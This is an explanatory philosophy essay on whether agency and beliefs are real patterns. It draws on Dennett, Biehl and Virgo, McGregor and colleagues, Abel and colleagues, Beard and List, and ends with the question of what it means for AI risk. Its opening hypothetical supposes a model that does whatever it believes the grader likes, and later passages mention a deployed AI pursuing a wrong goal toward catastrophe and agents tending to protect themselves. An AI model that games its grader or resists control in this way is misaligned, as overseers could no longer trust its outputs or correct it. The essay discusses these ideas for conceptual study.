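Suppose somebody ran this experiment and the model still did whatever it believed the grader liked. Saying that the model wants the grader's approval would then predict its choices well. But its weights also determine everything it writes, so a long enough calculation from them would predict the same choices without mentioning approval. People disagree about whether "wanting" would describe something real in the model or would only be a shortcut for that calculation.

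### Martians on Wall Street

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this difficulty with a thought experiment that Dennett discusses in *True Believers*. In it, Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do by tracking particles. Where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, they see only particles, yet they can work out the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead. They don't need to think about people's beliefs, just as an engineer doesn't need to think about a thermostat's. If having beliefs just means being predictable from the intentional stance, people seem to have beliefs only relative to observers who can't predict their behavior without attributing beliefs to them.

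Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker phone in an order for 500 General Motors shares, and predict exactly how the broker's fingers and vocal cords will move. The broker could have dialled with the other hand, or a colleague could have made the call, with the same effect on the market. The Martians miss the pattern if they don't see that all these movements are ways of placing the same order. Similarly, someone who knows one spark plug atom by atom doesn't understand a petrol engine unless they realise that a differently made plug would do the same job.

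Dennett also imagined a predicting contest between a human and a Martian. The human hears Mrs Gardner on the phone, asking the caller, who is bringing the boss to dinner, to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car with two people and a bottle will arrive within the hour. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating many details, including how the car will brake to avoid a collision at a junction five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

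Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw, since a Martian who competes with a human is already treating the human as having beliefs. He thought a disguise could fix this. He added that any being that observes, predicts and communicates must see itself as having beliefs and desires, so the Martians could not lack these concepts. That argument is plausible, but it doesn't help us decide whether thermostats or bacteria are agents.

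The Martians could also know every fact about the broker. They could calculate what would have happened if the broker had used the other hand, if a colleague had called, or if anything else had been different. They would lack only a short way of describing what all the variations have in common. Dennett's reply therefore depends on whether the existence of a short description is a fact about the world or about the people who need one.

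### Stripes under the noise

Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that whether a pattern is real is a fact about the world. His simplest example was a picture of five black bars, made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones. He printed six versions with different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if there isn't much noise, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it takes fewer. On his definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if nobody ever finds that description.

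If noise has changed a share n of the dots, an efficient code needs roughly this many bits to identify them:

bits = 900 × [−n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n)]

The rule for the bars takes a few more bits. With 1% noise, the list takes about 73 bits. With 25% noise, it takes about 730, so knowing about the bars still saves nearly a fifth of the 900 bits. With 50% noise, it takes all 900 bits, and there is no pattern left, even though the same program printed the picture.

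This definition excludes the lectern more convincingly than Dennett's earlier argument did. In 1981 he said that attributing beliefs to the lectern told us nothing we didn't already know, which sounds like a fact about us rather than about the lectern. Under the new definition, the lectern is excluded because "it stays where it is" is shorter than any account of its beliefs, whether the observer is a person or a Martian.

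Dennett also described a world whose physics is completely known, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Some arrangements persist, such as the five-cell glider, which moves one square diagonally every four ticks. In principle, one could build a working computer from gliders and similar shapes. Dennett cites an estimate that a version that can also copy itself would take about ten trillion cells, which would need a screen some three kilometres wide.

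Such a computer could play chess. Someone who knew the rule and the state of every cell could predict its next move by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. But if they realised that it was playing chess, they could often predict the move by looking for a good one. People want this shortcut because their time and brainpower are limited, but it works because of how the cells are arranged. Nearly all other arrangements of the same cells wouldn't play chess.

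We can still describe a system as an agent after we understand how it works, just as a chess program still plays chess after a student has read its code. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on AI safety, claims that a system "stops looking like 'an agent'" once we perfectly understand how it works inside, which might suggest that agency depends on the observer's ignorance. But the essay immediately adds that the agent description then becomes one of several we can use, and a note says that how well a description compresses what we observe is not subjective.

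### Between fact and fiction

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity is in the empty hole, but an engineer who ignores it will misjudge how the ring balances. One critic objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another that they are obviously real. Dennett took this disagreement as a sign that the comparison was apt. He contrasted centres of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is defined just as exactly but has no scientific use.

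Dennett's position is therefore milder than that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs had to be structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. It is stronger than the view, which Dennett associates with Richard Rorty, that the pattern exists only in the minds of the people who see it. Rorty could say that people who explain one another by beliefs and desires just encourage one another to think that it works. Dennett answered that astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, although people have by selling them.

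A pattern can be real without being the only one in the data. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot by assuming that the bars continue, and is right 75% of the time. Brown has found order in what Jones dismisses as noise, and is right 95% of the time. If each bet is £1 at even odds, Jones gains 50p a bet on average and Brown gains 90p. But if Brown's calculations take twice as long, Jones can place two bets in the same time and gain £1 on average. Jones's pattern isn't an illusion, even if Brown calls it a mere appearance, because Jones would go broke if the pattern were illusory.

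### One thermostat, two sets of beliefs

Dennett's test is about successful prediction. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume instead that we already know how a system works, and ask whether we can consistently read beliefs and a goal into it. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of choosing actions without seeing the whole situation.)

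An interpretation, as Biehl and Virgo use the term, describes an imaginary world that the system takes itself to be in. It assigns each of the system's internal states a belief, which consists of probabilities for the possible states of that world. It represents the goal as a table of rewards for each action in each situation. The interpretation is consistent if every input changes the belief as Bayes' rule requires and the system always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Biehl and Virgo call a system together with a consistent interpretation an agent.

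A simplified thermostat shows how this works. Every minute its sensor reads "cold" or "warm", and it runs the heater for that minute only if the reading is "cold". Suppose it believes that a coin toss decides each minute whether the room is cold or warm, and that the sensor is right 90% of the time. After a reading of "cold", its belief that the room is cold should be

P(cold | "cold") = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

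Suppose also that it earns 1 point for heating a cold room or not heating a warm one, and loses 1 point otherwise. After a reading of "cold", running the heater earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, and leaving it off loses an average of 0.8. The coin decides the next minute's temperature whatever the heater does, so planning ahead is unnecessary and the heater should be on, as it is. By the same reasoning, it should be off after a reading of "warm", so the interpretation is consistent.

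Now reverse both the belief about the sensor and the goal:

| | Ordinary interpretation | Reversed interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| How often it thinks the sensor is right | 90% | 10% |
| Which rooms it wants to heat | cold ones | warm ones |
| Its belief after a reading of "cold" | 90% sure the room is cold | 90% sure the room is warm |
| What it does after a reading of "cold" | runs the heater | runs the heater |

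Both interpretations are consistent, and we can't determine which is right from the thermostat's internals alone. Both also attribute a false belief about coins to the thermostat. Biehl and Virgo allow this because they require only that a system's beliefs be consistent, and a system can reason well from false beliefs. If we also required the thermostat's beliefs about its sensor to fit the actual house, we could reject the reversed interpretation.

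Dennett had noticed a similar problem. With different attachments, a thermostat's control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are about a room only because of what it is connected to. He thought this ambiguity shrinks as a system gains more connections to the world. A thermostat that could also recognise shivering people, buy its own fuel and work out that Winnipeg is cold in December would be hard to adapt to another use without rebuilding it. Dennett credits McCarthy with comparing this to code-breaking, where a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions that both make sense.

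### Every system has an interpretation

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only what a system does, not how it works inside. They assume we know how it would respond to every possible series of inputs, and ask which combinations of beliefs and a goal would make that behaviour the best possible. The goal is always to make some event, called success, happen at least once. They call this approach *as-if agency*. They intend it to explain in what sense even a thermostat acts like an agent, while leaving open whether a "true" agent needs something more.

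They proved that every system has at least one such interpretation, and most have many. Some are trivial, such as one in which nothing the system does can affect whether it succeeds, so everything it does is equally good. A deterministic system, which always responds to the same inputs in the same way, even has an interpretation in which its behaviour is the only best choice, because it believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. For example, we can interpret a stone as believing that it will fail forever if it moves.

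McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" for tests that recognise agents by their behaviour. It shows that such a test can't just check whether some goal would make the behaviour optimal, but it is less of a problem for a test that also counts the length of the description, as Orseau and colleagues' Bayesian comparison does. If we interpret a complicated machine as believing that it must do exactly what it does, we have to list everything it does to state that belief, so the interpretation doesn't shorten the description. Dennett made the same point about giving each picture of dots its own name. There are so many possible pictures that the names would have to be 900 bits long.

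Two sensible interpretations of the same behavior can also conflict. Suppose a stranded hiker sets off a flare and thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody saw it. If somebody did, help will come whatever the hiker does next, but otherwise the hiker will be rescued only by walking to the road. The hiker should therefore walk, even though walking matters only in the unlikely case. Someone watching could say that the hiker is sure nobody saw the flare, or that the hiker thinks somebody probably did but is preparing for the other possibility. Both explanations fit. McGregor and colleagues show that the first kind of explanation is always available in their framework, because a system that acts optimally behaves as if it had updated its beliefs on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded.

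They admit that their framework can't yet determine which of the possible interpretations is better or more natural. They suspect the answer has to do with limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

### A passenger on a moving train

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that someone has to make beforehand. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency into four conditions and argue that each depends on the frame.

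An agent needs a boundary, but there may be several reasonable places to draw it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or of the surroundings. An agent must also be the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't meet this condition. Formal methods for identifying the source, such as Kenton and colleagues', can give different answers depending on which variables the modeller includes.

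The other two conditions concern goals and adaptation. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Finally, an agent must adapt its behavior. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

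Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary, though they leave open how to choose one and suggest that predictive power might be a guide. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work. They make a good case that agency depends on a frame, but this doesn't show that agency is arbitrary.

Velocity also depends on a frame. Suppose that a passenger walks forwards at 1 metre a second on a train going at 30. The passenger's velocity is 1 metre a second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the ground. Neither answer is arbitrary, because each is fixed once we choose the frame, and a simple rule connects them:

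velocity relative to ground = velocity relative to train + velocity of train

Some facts are the same in both frames. If the carriage door is 10 metres ahead of the passenger, the passenger reaches it after 10 seconds whether we measure from the train or from the platform.

We can convert a velocity from one frame of reference to another with a formula, but nobody has a formula that does this for agency. Kenton and colleagues, for example, hold that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself but is one together with its designers. Agency is less arbitrary than velocity in another respect, because some frames for agency are much more useful than others, while the laws of motion work equally well from a moving train and from the platform. Saying that a rock wants to convince people that it is a rock doesn't help us predict anything new about it.

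Some facts about agency also stay the same in every frame. If someone opens a window in January, a working thermostat runs the heater for longer, and a broken one doesn't. That difference remains whether we draw the boundary around the sensor, the thermostat or the whole house. It is fairer to call the dispute about adaptation arbitrary, since two people could agree on everything a system will ever do and disagree only about whether to call it adaptive.

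### Two accounts of Ella

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that different interpretations of a person could describe the same facts, just as 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius describe the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison understated the difference, because two good interpretations can make different predictions.

In his example, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Suppose they each make the same 100 yes-or-no predictions about her. Both are right in 85 cases and both are wrong in 5. They disagree in the other 10, and each is right in half of those, so each is right 90% of the time overall. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can learn from the other how to improve.

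Two theories of Ella's behaviour may disagree about something as serious as whether she will take her own life. Dennett held that even the outcome might not show which theory was true, since each allows for some wrong predictions. He accepted that someone who examined the last moments closely enough would find evidence for the correct prediction, but thought this would mean abandoning the intentional stance for a more detailed kind of description. There could be two equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour, and no deeper fact to decide between them.

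This is easy to accept for a thermostat but hard to accept for a person, who surely either intended something or didn't. But Dennett thought such conflicts would rarely matter in practice for systems as complex as human beings. He also didn't think every interpretation was acceptable. If we suppose that Ella fired a gun because she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, we soon have to add so many other assumptions that we can reject the theory.

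### Weeds, species and temperature

In an online debate in 2026, SJ_Beard argued that agency is not a natural kind. Natural kinds are categories that reflect how the world is, rather than ones people have constructed to serve their interests. Beard modelled the argument on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, which compares people to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. We could know all this and still ask whether it is the same club, but there would be nothing more to find out. Parfit thought that once we knew how a future person's body, memories and character were connected to mine, asking whether that person would be me could be empty in the same way.

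Beard thinks agency works like this too. Once we know how a system maintains its boundary, models itself, processes information and acts, there is no further fact to discover about whether it is really an agent. The word "agent" is a useful summary when people deal with one another, but it may mislead us about AI systems.

Beard was especially worried that people who treat agency as a natural kind also assume an ideal form of it, in which a real agent maximises a single measure of value. People don't do this, so they seem defective. The usual argument for this ideal is that anyone who doesn't maximise can be money-pumped, like the person who kept paying to swap drinks. Beard answers with another of Parfit's ideas, that someone might prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and a good lawyer to a bad one, but have no preference between writing and law. This person can avoid the pump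 by never giving up a career for one that isn't definitely better, without ranking writing against law.

That is a good answer to the money pump, but several people replied that it counts against only one theory of agency. Many accounts of agency don't require an agent to maximise anything.

Others defended agency as a natural kind. One judged categories by their usefulness to science, as the philosopher W. V. Quine did, and argued that agency is as natural as various other concepts in biology. Beard might be applying a higher standard that would also exclude those concepts. Another thought that evolution makes agency a natural category, especially for organisms that can move, sense their surroundings and handle things. Beard agreed that "natural kind" is probably not itself a natural kind, because which boundaries seem clear depends partly on our interests.

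Beard's examples of useful constructs included weeds, species and temperature, which are constructs to very different degrees. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so a botanist can't identify one without knowing what the gardener wants. People invented temperature scales, but a stove would be just as hot without them. Species are in between. Most animals clearly belong to one species, but some populations interbreed just enough that biologists have to decide whether to count them as one species or two.

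Agency seems more like a species than like the category of weeds. A plant counts as a weed because people don't want it there, but *E. coli* swims for longer towards sugar whatever anybody wants from it. Like species, agency seems to have clear cases and a disputed border. Beard is probably right that nothing in nature marks exactly where agents begin, but biologists work well with many categories that have no exact border.

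### A driving licence and the ability to drive

Dennett sometimes defines an agent as a system that we can predict well from the intentional stance. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, accepts Dennett's test but treats successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as its definition. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having the licence isn't what makes them able to. Physicists believe in gravity because they need it to explain how things move. Likewise, List argues, if we can't adequately explain a system without attributing beliefs and goals to it, that is evidence that it really is an agent.

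A critic could say that AI systems are really just mechanisms, even if it is useful to talk as if they had goals. List argues in reply that a correct description at one level doesn't make a description at another level false. People are also physical systems, but we explain how they vote by what they want.

List's account of causes supports this reply. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without that intention, her arm would have stayed down, but with the same intention and slightly different brain activity, it would still have gone up. The intention therefore made the difference, and the exact state of each neuron did not. Dennett used a simpler example, a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". Its meaning to passers-by is a better guide to how many come in than the colour of its lettering.

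The comparison with gravity is weaker because physicists can't explain a stone's fall without gravity, but one can in principle explain each move of a chess program from its circuits alone. We need beliefs and goals only if we also want to know why many differently built machines would have made the same move. This is much the same as Dennett's reply about the stockbroker, and convincing for the same reason.

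List's approach also allows for misleading evidence of agency. Imagine a chess machine that does no planning and only looks up each position in an enormous table of good moves. We could predict its moves very well by assuming that it wants to win, so by Dennett's test it would be an intentional system. But List defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. If the table contains nothing of that kind, List could say that the machine only seemed to be an agent.

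Dennett would probably doubt that this machine could exist. He thought the number of situations a flexible system has to deal with grows so fast that the system must represent them compactly. If so, his test and List's would rarely give different results in practice. As List says, whether present AI systems have suitable internal states is largely a question for experiments. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates. That is some evidence that the models represent how things are, but it doesn't show that they represent how things should be.

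### Whether the predictions will last

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more practical difficulty in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. Many people fear that a powerful AI system will behave in a new way once deployed, perhaps causing human extinction, and they usually explain this by saying that it will have the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means that talk of goals predicts the system's behaviour, we need a reason to think it will keep doing so. Nobody has tested it in situations where it predicts extinction. Shah accepted the intentional stance as an explanation of what people mean by agency, but thought that an argument about AI risk needs something more, such as evidence about a system's internal workings, trends across systems or what training tends to produce.

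"It wants the cheese" perfectly predicts what both the mouse and the toy with a cheese sensor do until their movements stop having their usual effects. Then only the mouse adapts. Inspecting the toy's wiring would have revealed this difference, but more trials in the ordinary corridor would not have.

One can reply that a good interpretation has to predict a system's behavior in new conditions as well as familiar ones. We can find one using whatever we know about how the system works and how it learned. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* similarly says that understanding the mechanism seems the best way to predict how a system will respond to unfamiliar inputs. We can keep Dennett's definition this way, but we have to concede most of Shah's point, because the intentional stance's success so far is then not enough to predict what a system will do next.

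Some of these disagreements would make no observable difference, and Dennett himself didn't mind whether people called his view realism. Others should eventually lead to different findings. If Fodor was right, neuroscientists should find structures in the brain that correspond to particular beliefs. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected them to find a much better way of predicting people, which would make talk of beliefs obsolete. Dennett thought both views went well beyond the evidence, and that a more accurate method might be too cumbersome for anyone to want to use.

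The dispute about natural kinds also affects what we can infer about a system from some of its features. If a metal has the density and colour of gold, a chemist can predict its melting point, because the properties of gold occur together. If agency is a natural kind in this strong sense, a system that plans well and corrects its mistakes should probably have other features of agents, such as a tendency to protect itself. If Beard is right, a system may have some of these features without the others, and someone who infers one from the others will often be wrong. AI systems are a better test of this than animals, because evolution has favoured all of these features together in animals, while developers can train an AI system to plan without giving it a body to keep alive.
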